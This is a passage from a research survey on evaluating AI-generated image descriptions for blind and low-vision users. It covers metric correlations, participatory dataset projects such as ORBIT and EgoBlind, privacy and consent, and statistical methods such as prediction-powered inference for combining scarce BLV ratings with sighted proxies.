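| Relevance | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.00 → 0.19 | 0.11 → 0.24 |
| Irrelevance | 0.09 → 0.14 | −0.17 → −0.02 | −0.08 → 0.05 |

Every correlation rose, which is encouraging for such a simple change. But for overall quality, the correlation rose more with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings. With 68 descriptions, a correlation of 0.20 is still too low to distinguish reliably from zero.

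The formula itself is also odd. If all the vectors had length 1, the two article terms would cancel and leave plain CLIPScore. As printed, it works out to

$$|d|\cos(d,i) + (|c|-|d|)\cos(d,c),$$

so the article's influence depends on the lengths of the raw vectors. If the description's vector is the longer one, a closer fit to the article lowers the score. The researchers' code may scale the vectors differently, and they offered the formula only as a proof of concept.

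CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens and crops images to the centre, so it can miss most of an article's opening paragraph or a label near the edge of a photo.

*ContextRef* (2023) later compared more reference-free metrics with sighted ratings. Similarity-based metrics, like CLIPScore, predicted ratings given after seeing the image better than ratings given without it. Metrics based on the probability a model assigns to the text did not show this pattern. *ContextRef* puts more weight on the ratings given after seeing the image, partly because it says they correlate slightly better with BLV ratings. That reason is doubtful, because in the accessible version of the original study they correlate slightly worse on three of the four questions and clearly worse on the other. The other reason is stronger, since sighted people can only judge whether a description is true once they have seen the image.

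### Teaching CLIP the difference between descriptions and captions

*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, the failure to distinguish captions from descriptions. A caption accompanies a picture, while a description replaces it. For one photo, the caption gives Jimi Hendrix's name, the venue and the date, and the description says he is playing an electric guitar in a black and white photograph. Both match the photo, but someone who can't see it learns much more about it from the description.

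The researchers used Concadia, a collection of 96,918 images that each come with a description and a caption. Unmodified CLIP scored the description higher only 49.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss. For each image, they then trained CLIP to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{description}} - s_{\text{caption}}\big),$$

where $s$ is CLIP's similarity score. This is the same loss that developers use to train a reward model on preference labels, with the description always as the chosen text. Nobody had to rate anything, because the labels came from how people had used each text.

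They also tried a second objective, called IIT-DAS, that confines the difference between descriptions and captions to one part of the model's internal activity. For each objective, they either adjusted all of CLIP's weights or trained a small set of added weights (LoRA). After training, the models scored the description higher in roughly 86% to 90% of cases. Adjusting all the weights damaged CLIP's ability to classify ordinary images, while LoRA preserved much more of it.

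Zur and colleagues compared the results with the same 68 descriptions and ratings. These are the correlations with overall quality:

| Version of CLIP | BLV raters | Sighted, before seeing the image | Sighted, after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| First objective, all weights | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| First objective, LoRA | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| IIT-DAS, all weights | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
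| IIT-DAS, LoRA | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best versions correlate slightly more with BLV ratings than with sighted ones, as an accessibility metric should, but the advantage is too small to rely on. The paper reports a correlation of 0.29 ± 0.03 for the LoRA version, where the margin covers only variation between five training runs. Accounting for the small number of descriptions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.49.

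Retraining did not help the metric recognise irrelevant detail. The researchers expected this, because they left the articles out.

Training on Concadia may also have taught CLIP to count names against a description, which BLV readers would not want. When the researchers traced which words affected the score, Hendrix's name raised the total but lowered the part that separates descriptions from captions. This is a sensible pattern to learn from Concadia, because names are less common in its descriptions than in its captions. But BLV people in interviews consistently wanted to know who was in a picture. Labels taken from existing descriptions reflect their writers' habits, including what those writers leave out.

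### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

Researchers increasingly score captions with trained models and AI judges instead of word counts. The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes this shift and gives CLAIR and FLEUR as examples of metrics that use a language model to score a caption and explain the score. *CaptionQA* (2025), which focuses on practical uses of multimodal models, examines whether a caption is as useful as the image. Published tests of these newer methods against blind and low-vision (BLV) users' ratings of still images are hard to find.

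An AI judge's scores may still favour what sighted people prefer. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) warns that reference-based metrics often reflect the preferences of sighted annotators, and notes that researchers often instruct AI judges to rate how well a text agrees with a reference. A judge with that instruction may treat "tinned" and "canned" as equivalent, but it can still mark a description down for including a best-before date that the reference left out.

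An, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test against BLV ratings in *Can LVLMs and Automatic Metrics Capture Underlying Preferences of Blind and Low-Vision...*, an earlier paper from the group behind VL-Guide. They used 98 rated answers to requests such as help entering a particular shop. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship.

| Metric | Overall rating | Average of the other four ratings |
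| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| LongCLIP, for longer texts | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| PAC-S | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Polos, without references | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Context-aware CLIPScore | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| ImageReward | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| BLIP score | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With 98 answers, chance alone would often produce values as far from zero as 0.13. Only the BLIP score, at 0.15, is farther from zero, and one such result is unsurprising with this many metrics. The context-aware CLIPScore did worst, so its gains on Wikipedia did not carry over to walking directions.

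The same metrics track ratings much more closely on standard caption datasets rated by sighted people, where CLIPScore reaches a tau of 0.51 on one set of photos. Differences other than the raters' blindness could explain part of the drop. The directions were much longer than ordinary captions, often too long for CLIP to process in full. An and colleagues also removed low-quality answers before the BLV participants saw them, which left less variation for a metric to predict. Having sighted people rate the same 98 answers would show how much of the drop remains. VL-Guide's later scorer handles long texts better, but Kim and colleagues tested it mostly on labels from sighted people.

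### A test with audio descriptions

Venugopalan and colleagues compared automatic scores with blind and sighted people's ratings in their 2026 study of audio descriptions for YouTube videos. An AI judge rated each script on the four qualities from *VideoA11y*. One version of the judge compared the script with a professional description, and the other used the video and a transcript of the speech. The table gives rank correlations between the judge's scores and human ratings of the same quality.

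| Quality | Judge with reference, sighted raters | Judge with reference, BLV raters | Judge with video, BLV raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Descriptive | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Objective | Not reported | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Accurate | Not reported | −0.26 | 0.24 |

The reference-based judge matched the two groups' ratings about equally well on the two qualities that can be compared. This differs from what Kapur and Kreiss found, perhaps because pairs of blind and sighted professionals wrote these references. But the groups rated different sets of videos, and the BLV figures come from 28 ratings by seven people. The result is a reason to run the experiment on still images, but it is too weak to rely on yet.

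Venugopalan and colleagues present the change in the accuracy correlation from −0.26 to 0.24 as a benefit of dropping the reference, arguing that the reference-based judge penalised correct details that the professional had left out. This is plausible, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a high correlation would not necessarily be a good sign. If BLV listeners believe a script that names the wrong fruit, a sound accuracy metric should score it lower than they do. It makes more sense to test that metric against ratings from sighted people who have checked the video, and to use BLV ratings to test scores for clarity, relevance and length.

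## Collecting images, questions and judgments from blind people

Most studies that asked blind and low-vision (BLV) people to rate descriptions recruited fewer than 50, partly because there are few people to ask. Other obstacles, such as awkward software, vague consent and tasks that are too long, are easier to fix. In several projects, blind people have already filmed videos, asked questions and written descriptions.

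### Why direct labels are scarce

*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a World Health Organization figure of 2.2 billion people with impaired vision, but that includes many who only need glasses. A common estimate is that about 43 million people are blind, or roughly one in 200. A pool of 20,000 crowd workers would therefore include only about 100 blind people, even if blind people signed up as often as everyone else. They probably sign up less often, because many crowd work sites don't work properly with screen readers.

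*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes recruitment in unusual detail. The ORBIT project asked BLV people to film their own belongings, to help develop apps that users can teach to recognise a particular set of keys or mug. In 2020 the team advertised on social media and through a charity and a college for blind students, and offered £50 in vouchers. They hoped for 100 contributors and got 48. Another 64 people showed interest but dropped out, apparently 43 after reading the instructions and 21 after installing the app. For a second phase, the team recruited in several English-speaking countries, lowered their goal from 300 people to 125, and got 52.

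ORBIT first asked contributors for eight videos of each of ten objects, and only two of the 48 contributors finished all ten. Filming is much more work than rating, so these figures probably overstate how many people would abandon a rating task.

The software used for collection can also cause problems. *What's in an ALT Tag?* (Muehlbradt and Kane, 2022) had blind people and their sighted partners write in a shared Google document. The blind participants' screen readers announced the partner's edits while the partner was talking, and text moved around while the blind participants were working on it. The ORBIT team built its own accessible app, but it ran only on iPhones and iPads and crashed for some people for reasons the team could not find. It also needed a good internet connection, which excluded some poorer contributors.

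A company that trains image models could easily afford to pay BLV people for preference labels, even with the overhead. Suppose it wants three BLV people to judge each of 1,000 pairs of descriptions, and each judgment takes 90 seconds. The 75 hours of work would cost $3,000 at $40 an hour, and would take 15 people if nobody works for more than five hours. The timings are guesses, and the total leaves out recruitment, technical support and checking, which may well cost more than the ratings.

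It is harder to measure how often researchers return to the same volunteers. Theodorou and colleagues found that people's expectations about pay varied by location and depended on what others had offered before, which suggests that earlier projects had already approached some of these communities. The study's first contributors were mostly older, technically confident users of AI apps. If every team recruits through the same charities and mailing lists, a few such people could end up representing blind and low-vision users in many datasets.

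### Privacy and consent

Photos from blind people often contain private information that the photographer may not know is there. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (Tseng, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that more than 10% of over 40,000 photos from the VizWiz app leaked private information. Often, that information was the reason for the photo. In *VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019), 1,403 of the photos with private content came with questions, and 62% of these questions asked directly about that content. Blurring a prescription to protect the patient also prevents a sighted rater from checking the dose.

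An ORBIT researcher watched every video to check for personal details, which took about an hour per 100 videos. At that rate, checking 35 videos from each of 300 contributors would take more than 100 hours. The team sometimes trimmed a video so that it could be kept, for example when a car's number plate was visible only at the beginning and end.

In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), most of the 13 blind participants supported sharing data from a study to improve technology, but participants were concerned about commercial use, the metadata attached to their files, and not being told what effect their data had. The sample is too small to estimate how many blind people would refuse to share their data, but a consent form can address each of these concerns.

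A company such as Be My Eyes receives photos and questions from blind users every day, so it should find contributors more easily than a university can. Consent needs more care on such an app, because someone who needs a letter read aloud can't easily study the terms first. Tseng and colleagues warn that companies may keep such images, train AI models on them and license the result for revenue. An app can reduce the pressure to agree by asking separately for permission to train on users' data, and by helping them whatever they answer.

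### What blind people controlled in four projects

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people can have quite different roles in work called "participatory". *Disability-first design and creation of a dataset showing private visual information* (Sharma, Stangl and colleagues, 2023) describes BIV-Priv, for which BLV people took the photos but did not label them. In Muehlbradt and Kane's captioning study, BLV participants wrote and asked questions about pictures they had not chosen.

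| Project | Photos or videos | Questions | Checking | Captions, names or answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muehlbradt and Kane | The researchers' selection | Blind partners | Both partners | Both partners |
| ORBIT | BLV contributors | None | Researchers | BLV contributors named their objects |
| BIV-Priv | BLV photographers | None | Researchers | Researchers outlined the objects |
| EgoBlind | Blind video creators | Blind people and GPT-4o | Sighted and blind volunteers | University students |

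None of the four collected preference labels from BLV people on competing AI descriptions.

### Writing captions in pairs

Muehlbradt and Kane recruited six blind people, who each brought a sighted friend, spouse or roommate. Each pair sat together for about two hours, with one laptop per person, and worked on the same 15 photos. Five photos of people were meant for a clothing catalogue, five of places for a blind friend planning a house, and five from a trip for the traveller's album.

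The sighted partner usually described a photo first. The blind partner then asked questions, and the two agreed on a caption. They had 15 minutes for each set. Afterwards they tried to cut their captions by about half, which showed what they considered essential.

The pairs produced 72 captions, averaging 45 words. Sighted partners supplied 69% of the text and blind partners 31%, including words they dictated. These shares understate what the blind partners contributed, because they also asked 198 questions. About 36% of the questions concerned an attribute such as colour, shape or size, 18% the composition of the picture, 11% whether something looked attractive or old, and 9% emotions. Some were checks for omissions, such as "Is there anything else important?"

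These questions changed later descriptions. After one blind man asked about the colour of someone's clothes, his partner began to mention colours without being asked. Another man left fabrics and textures out of the captions he dictated, and his wife stopped describing them. A contractor who never meets a blind user gets no such feedback, and could keep leaving out colours for thousands of labels.

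The software caused some of the unequal division of work. Only two of the six blind partners typed, and the others dictated. While the sighted partner was writing the final version, the blind partner often had to hold a comment or wait. Blind participants estimated that they did between 20% and 60% of the work.

The study doesn't show that captions written in pairs are better than others, because nobody outside the pairs rated them and the researchers had no reliable measure of quality. Five sighted partners thought that working together had improved the captions, and three blind partners thought theirs were better than the ones they usually found online. They may have been right, but they were judging captions they had just helped write, and people tend to favor their own work.

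Pairs can also introduce errors. While shortening a caption, one pair changed the description of a small window with a T shape in it to "keyhole window", which is a different shape. Others removed phrases such as "looks like", so guesses became statements. Only the sighted partner could have caught the window mistake, by looking at the photo again.

Caption length also varied a lot between pairs. One pair averaged about 23 words and another nearly 80, so a model trained on one pair's captions would learn that pair's tastes. Including the shortening and the interviews, the study took about 24 hours of participants' time for 72 captions, or 20 minutes per caption. That is too slow for a large training set, but a few dozen sessions could supply good examples and instructions for other raters.

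### Filming belongings and fake documents

ORBIT let its contributors decide which objects were worth recognising. Many filmed keys, wallets and white canes, but the collection also includes a patio gate, a face mask and dog waste. A sighted team choosing the objects could easily have missed dog waste.

Contributors filmed videos instead of taking photos because a video was likely to show the object in at least some frames. They put one hand beside the object as an anchor, held the phone close and drew it slowly back towards their body, then turned the object and repeated the movement. The researchers accepted poor framing as long as the object was visible at some point, so the data included the kinds of framing mistakes that a real app has to handle.

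Theodorou and colleagues also measured how much each demand on contributors improved the result. They trained a recognition model with different numbers of videos per object:

| Training videos per object | Accuracy on test videos |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 36.2% |
| 2 | 43.6% |
| 4 | 46.6% |
| 6 | 46.3% |

They then cut the request from six training videos to five. They also cut the number of objects from ten to five, after a test suggested this would lower accuracy by about five percentage points. A rating project could similarly check whether a second batch of ratings from each person changes the outcome before asking for a third.

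The second phase asked for 35 videos per person and tried two ways of paying. In the first round, the team gave £25 to a charity for each person who finished. The 21 people who took part sent about 20 videos each, and several complained that they wanted the money themselves. In the next round, a charity paid people directly, and 31 people sent about 31 videos each. Direct pay probably helped, but the charity also handled communication and technical support, and that could account for much of the improvement.

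About 100 people contributed videos across both phases, but the published dataset has only 67 contributors, according to A11y Paradise's summary page, *ORBIT Dataset*. The page also lists a later Indian version with 12 contributors and 76 objects. Even successful projects of this kind get their data from a few dozen people.

BIV-Priv used props to protect privacy. Twenty-six BLV photographers took 1,176 pictures of 16 types of object, such as fake bank statements, prescriptions and pregnancy tests. Stangl's *Safeguarding Private Visual Information* describes the plan to send out props representing information that blind people themselves consider private, with instructions in braille and a QR code. Two researchers later checked each picture for real personal details and consulted a third when they disagreed. They removed about one in eight pictures even though the documents were fake, leaving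 1,028.

Props make it possible to publish realistic photos of a "prescription", but nobody needed to know what it said. The dataset has no questions, so *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) used made-up ones to test models on it. The dataset is useful for testing whether a model can read or hide a label, but it reveals little about what a patient wants to hear first.

### Who asked the questions in EgoBlind

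EgoBlind's videos come from blind people's daily lives. Xiao and colleagues downloaded 478 long videos by blind creators from sites such as Bilibili and TikTok, got the creators' consent for non-commercial research, and cut the videos into 1,329 clips (1,392 according to the abstract). *VIABench* uses 761 videos that blind people recorded or shared.

GPT-4o wrote the first draft of most of the questions. Xiao and colleagues found only 541 usable questions in the videos, so they asked GPT-4o to act as a blind person and write more, which produced 16,560. Sixty-three sighted volunteers cut these to 5,080, and by then people had edited more than 80% of the remaining questions. Next, 111 blind volunteers reviewed a sample of about 1,500, scored from 0 to 5 how likely someone would be to ask each question in a given situation, and suggested about 300 new ones. The researchers dropped questions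 with an average score below 1 and applied what they had learned to the rest of the dataset.

At most about 840 of EgoBlind's 5,311 final questions (16%) came directly from blind people. Blind people also saw a sample of 1,500, but even if the two sets didn't overlap, they had asked or seen only about 44% of the final questions. The abstract therefore overstates their role when it says that they asked or verified the final questions. So when Li and colleagues rewrote EgoBlind's answers for PAVE, they were mostly improving replies to questions that GPT-4o had drafted.

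Twenty-one university students wrote the answers, three or four for each question. For each question, one student could see and edit GPT-4o's answer if there was one, while the others started from the video. The paper's human accuracy of 87.4% comes from three more students, so it measures how well students agree with other students. A blind person might have found some of the "correct" answers useless.

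### Simulated blindness

The blind volunteers' scores are a useful test of how well blind people's questions can be simulated, because GPT-4o generated questions a blind person might ask and sighted people corrected them. Some of these questions scored very well. Every volunteer gave the top score to a question about whether it was safe to cross the road, and most gave high scores to questions about finding an entrance or a crossing.

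Other guesses were poor. For almost every question set in the home, more than 60% of the scores were 2 or below. Volunteers explained that they already had a mental map of their home and needed help only if something had changed. They didn't need to ask where the nearest chair was, as someone who had just closed their eyes probably would. Fewer than half responded positively to questions about obstacles ahead, possibly because blind people already find many of them with a cane. About 80% gave low scores to questions such as what an advertisement at the bus stop said.

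Blindfold exercises have the same weakness. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) had sighted people do difficult tasks while blindfolded. Afterwards, these participants judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than participants who had simulated another impairment or none did. They had experienced the initial difficulty of blindness without the skills that blind people learn later. A blindfolded rater might therefore prefer a description full of warnings and basic directions that an experienced cane user would find tiresome.

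In *The Promise of Empathy*, Bennett and Rosner (2019) argue more broadly that exercises meant to build empathy can push disabled people further away from the design process, and that disabled people's own experience should guide it instead. For example, a team that has used blindfolds to simulate blindness may feel less need to hire a blind rater.

Simulation is still useful for finding some practical barriers. A sighted developer who turns off the screen and tries to submit a rating with a screen reader can discover an unlabelled button within minutes. But even if the developer finds no problems, BLV people need to test the page, because they use different devices, settings and shortcuts.

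Simulated footage also has limits. According to Xiao and colleagues, sighted actors filmed the videos for *Video Question Answering for People with Visual Impairments* (2024). Actors can easily film a street or a shop, but they are less likely to walk close to a kerb or wall for safety, as the blind people who filmed EgoBlind's videos often do, or to have a cane or guide dog block the camera.

### A workable procedure

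A team could combine the better parts of these projects to collect preference labels as follows:

1. **Start with the contributor's own photo.** The app records the question and what the person is trying to do. It asks separately for permission to use the photo for research, commercial training and public release. A trained checker looks for private details before any other rater sees the photo. As Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, blind people can't visually inspect the photos they provide, so the checker should tell the contributor what is visible and offer to delete the photo.
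2. **Let the contributor judge first.** The page puts each description under its own heading, lets people replay it, and offers "no preference" and "can't tell" as answers. Nothing on the page moves or updates by itself. BLV people who use speech, braille and magnification try it on several kinds of device before the study starts.
3. **Have a sighted person check the facts.** The checker lists false claims and important omissions in both descriptions but does not choose between them. The contributor hears the list, can ask questions and then chooses again. The dataset keeps both choices.
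4. **Pay the contributor directly and by the hour.** Paid time includes training and dealing with technical problems. The team starts with a small batch and looks at the results before asking for more.

The second choice in step 3 matters most when an error sounds plausible. A contributor might first pick a description that states the wrong medicine dose because it is direct, then switch to a hedged but correct one after hearing the checker's list. Training on the first choice alone would reward the wrong dose, but leaving it out would lose the evidence that the contributor likes direct answers.

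Checkers should work from a fixed list and change partners from time to time. In the captioning study, sighted partners learned to leave out what their blind partners seemed not to want. This helps in conversation, but a checker who does the same could leave out a detail that would have changed the contributor's mind.

The published dataset should report how much each group of raters can see, when their vision loss began, which access tools they use, how the team recruited them, how many dropped out and how many labels each person gave. Twenty raters are much less informative if one of them supplied half the labels. EgoBlind's paper reports that about 73% of its volunteers were men, more than half worked in massage, most had been blind from birth, and they came from 46 Chinese cities. Their data may therefore be a poor guide to what a retired woman who is gradually losing her sight would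 ask. In a very small group, an exact age, diagnosis and occupation could identify someone, so it is safer to publish totals and let people leave questions blank.

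## Combining a few blind ratings with many sighted ones

A careful collection project might produce a few hundred labels from blind and low-vision (BLV) people, while a data company can supply tens of thousands from sighted contractors. If a team trains on all of them together, the BLV labels have almost no effect. Statisticians have better ways to combine a small trusted sample with a large doubtful one, and machine learning researchers have built models that treat groups of raters separately. There seems to be no published test of either approach on BLV people's ratings of image descriptions.

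### Pooling the labels

Suppose 80% of blind raters and 40% of sighted raters prefer text A to text B (made-up figures). If a share $p$ of the raters is blind, the share of the whole pool that prefers A is

$$0.8p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.4p.$$

If 5% of the raters are blind, 42% of the pool prefers A, so B wins. A wins only if more than 25% of the raters are blind. A reward model trained on labels from the pool with 5% blind raters would score B 0.32 points higher than A, while one trained only on the blind raters' labels would score A 1.39 points higher than B.

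Majority votes make this slightly worse. If three raters from this pool judge each pair, the chance that at least two are blind is less than 1%, and A wins the vote 38% of the time.

The team could give the blind raters' labels more weight. If 50 of 1,000 labels come from blind raters and each of these counts 19 times, the two groups carry equal weight and A gets 60%. But the result is about as noisy as an average of 190 equally weighted labels, and a careless blind rater who supplied ten of the 50 labels would account for a tenth of the total weight.

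It is also unclear why blind and sighted raters should have an equal say. If the descriptions are for blind people, sighted preferences matter only as evidence of what blind people would prefer, so it is more useful to ask how good that evidence is.

### Twelve direct ratings against any number of proxies

Suppose a team wants to know the average rating that BLV users would give to a model's descriptions. Sighted raters are off by $b$ on average, and individual ratings in both groups have a standard deviation of $s$. The expected squared error of an average is then

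$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N} \ \text{ for } N \text{ sighted ratings,} \qquad \frac{s^2}{n} \ \text{ for } n \text{ direct ratings from BLV users.}$$

More sighted ratings shrink $s^2/N$ but leave $b^2$ unchanged. With a made-up bias of 0.3 points and a spread of 1 point, the errors are:

| Ratings | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 100 sighted | 0.100 |
| 10,000 sighted | 0.0901 |
| Unlimited sighted | 0.090 |
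| 4 direct | 0.250 |
| 11 direct | 0.091 |
| 12 direct | 0.083 |

Twelve direct ratings therefore beat any number of sighted ones. The break-even point is $s^2/b^2$, so it rises quickly as the bias shrinks. If the sighted raters' bias were only 0.1 points, the team would need more than 100 direct ratings to beat any number of sighted ones.

Under the formula, sighted ratings can also give the better estimate. Kreiss and colleagues had four BLV ratings for each description. If the sighted ratings had a bias of 0.3, seven of them would estimate the BLV average for one description slightly better than those four, with an expected squared error of 0.233 rather than 0.25.

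The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The direct ratings are independent.** Twelve ratings from three people are worth less than twelve from different people. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, they are worth only about six.
- **The direct raters are a random sample of the intended users.** If they mostly come from one mailing list and are themselves off by 0.2, the team needs more than 20 of them to beat unlimited proxies. If they are off by 0.3 or more, they never win.
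- **The team wants one average.** Separate estimates for 1,000 descriptions would take 12,000 direct ratings.
- **The bias matters for the decision.** If sighted raters score every text 0.3 points too high, they still put the texts in the right order. Trouble starts when the bias differs between texts, for example because sighted raters undervalue the longer ones.

Surveys about COVID-19 vaccines had a very similar problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) that a survey run through Facebook got about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated the share of vaccinated US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. At one point its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. A survey of about 1,000 people with much better sampling stayed close to the official figures. The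 arithmetic is the same for sighted proxies, although the survey respondents were reporting on themselves, so the bias came from who took part and not from guessing on behalf of others.

### Correcting the sighted average

The team doesn't have to choose between the two sets of ratings. It can have sighted people rate everything and BLV people rate a random subset, then use the subset to measure how far off the sighted ratings are. For description $i$, let $F_i$ be the sighted rating and $Y_i$ the BLV rating. The corrected average is

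$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{subset}} (Y_i - F_i).$$

Suppose sighted raters give 1,000 descriptions an average of 3.9. On a random subset of 100, the sighted average is 4.0 and the BLV average is 3.4. The sighted ratings are 0.6 too high on the subset, so subtracting 0.6 from 3.9 gives a corrected average of 3.3. This is lower than the 3.4 from the BLV ratings alone because sighted raters scored the subset 0.1 higher than the full set, so its descriptions were probably slightly better.

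Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues popularised this method in machine learning with *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), using a model's predictions in place of the sighted ratings. They note that survey statisticians already had the same formula for averages. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. The correction removes the bias however poor the proxies are, as long as the descriptions that BLV volunteers rate are chosen at random rather than by the volunteers.

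Whether the correction is also more precise than the subset alone depends on how well the two groups' ratings correlate. When the proxy set is very large, the error comes almost entirely from the differences $Y_i - F_i$. If both sets of ratings have the same spread $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the squared error is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-F)}{n} = \frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

The subset alone has a squared error of $s^2/n$, so the correction helps only if $2(1-\rho) < 1$, or a correlation above 0.5. At lower correlations, using the sighted ratings increases the error.

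*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces this problem by multiplying the proxies' contribution by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and 0 leaves the proxies out. With equal spreads and a very large proxy set, the best weight is $\rho$, and the squared error falls to $s^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. The next table shows what 100 BLV ratings would then be worth.

| Correlation | With the plain correction | With the best weight |
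| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

If the correlation is about 0.5, as in the Wikipedia study, tens of thousands of sighted ratings would be worth only about 33 extra BLV ratings. That may be enough to justify using sighted ratings that already exist, but it would be a poor reason to buy new ones. The threshold of 0.5 falls if the sighted ratings vary less than the BLV ones, which can happen when each sighted figure averages many people's ratings.

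The team has to estimate the best weight from the same few BLV ratings, which loses some precision. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for bell-shaped data, the weighted method beats using the BLV ratings alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of BLV ratings. With 12 ratings, that threshold is 0.32. A safer version, which estimates the weight on one half of the ratings and applies it to the other, needs a correlation above 0.5. With 100 ratings, the two thresholds drop to 0.10 and 0.14. The simpler version's error bars also tend to be too narrow. In one test with 20 labels from a protein dataset, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

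AI judges could supply the cheap ratings instead of sighted people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.63), which makes the human sample effectively about 1.5 times as large. The retrained version of CLIP, which correlates at 0.29 with BLV ratings, would make 100 BLV ratings as informative as about 109 at best. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many direct labels a study needs.

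This correction treats the direct ratings as the truth. That makes sense for whether a description is useful or too long, but not for whether the can contains pears, because it would pull sighted raters' checks towards the guesses of people who couldn't see the can.

### Comparing two models

A single correction can leave the wrong model in first place. Suppose model L writes long descriptions and model S writes short ones, and sighted raters undervalue length:

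| | Model L | Model S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True BLV average | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Sighted average | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| After one shared correction of +0.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| After separate corrections | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The BLV ratings are 0.5 higher than the sighted ones for L and 0.1 lower for S, so the average correction is +0.2. Adding the same number to both models' scores can't change their order. Mozer shows that the remaining error in the comparison equals the difference between the two gaps, however many direct ratings the team collects. The team can fix this by collecting a random subset of BLV ratings for each model and correcting each model's scores separately. The same applies to other comparisons, such as blurry photos against clear ones.

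Separate corrections use up BLV ratings quickly. If 120 ratings are split evenly across two models and three types of question, each combination gets only 20. The team should therefore decide beforehand which comparisons matter.

Training needs more than corrected averages, because a reward model has to score individual texts. PPI++ suggests a way to do this, by correcting the training loss:

$$\text{loss on BLV labels} + \lambda\,\big(\text{loss on all sighted labels} - \text{loss on sighted labels for the subset}\big).$$

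If the sighted labels bias the model towards short texts, the last term measures that bias on the subset and subtracts it. The method covers logistic regression, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry model when a text's score is a weighted sum of features. A team could use it to estimate how much BLV people value length, expressions of doubt or details they didn't ask for. A large neural reward model is much harder to analyse and could memorise a few hundred BLV labels.

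### Predicting individual raters

A different approach is to predict what particular people would say about a new text. Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did this for toxic online comments, where people often disagree. Their method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's score from the comment, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men.
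3. The program draws many juries of that kind from the real raters, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of these averages is the verdict.

The data came from 17,280 people who each rated at least 20 comments from 0 to 4. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from knowing who the rater was, which is encouraging for image descriptions because BLV people differ so much in how much detail they want. When 16 content moderators chose their own juries, about 14% of the verdicts changed.

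For image descriptions, a developer could give nine jury seats to screen reader users and three to people who magnify the screen. Each BLV rater would have to judge enough texts for the model to learn their tastes. At 90 seconds per rating, 60 people giving 20 ratings each would need 30 hours in total, which is affordable. Whether 60 people would be enough is unknown. The software blocks any group with too few raters to fill its seats, so a developer can't create blind jurors from sighted data.

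The model also uses information from raters who seem similar, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely on them too much when a group is small. Its predictions for a blind juror might then match sighted raters' answers on exactly the questions where real blind people disagree with them. A developer would have to check for this using BLV ratings that were kept out of the model's training data.

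*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used the same comments, but its model first predicted which group a comment was about, then how members of that group would rate it. Its predictions missed the group's average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Image descriptions don't need the first step, because the developer already knows who the readers are.

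Fleisig and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a rater's judgments was whether the rater thought toxic comments were a problem, which did slightly better than race. Three facts about a rater worked about as well as a full demographic profile. Similarly, a BLV rater's answer to "Do you want everything at once, or do you prefer to ask?" might be more informative than a diagnosis, and much less private. The researchers stress that predicted opinions are no substitute for recruiting the people concerned.

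Neither study reports results for blind raters. One passage in *Jury Learning* lists disability status among the traits in the data, but neither the paper's detailed description of the dataset nor the description by Fleisig and colleagues mentions it.

### Asking a model to imagine the group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how closely four language models from 2023 could imitate particular groups of people. They had each model answer as "a person with impaired vision" and compared its answers with those of people who have impaired vision and with imitations by people who don't.

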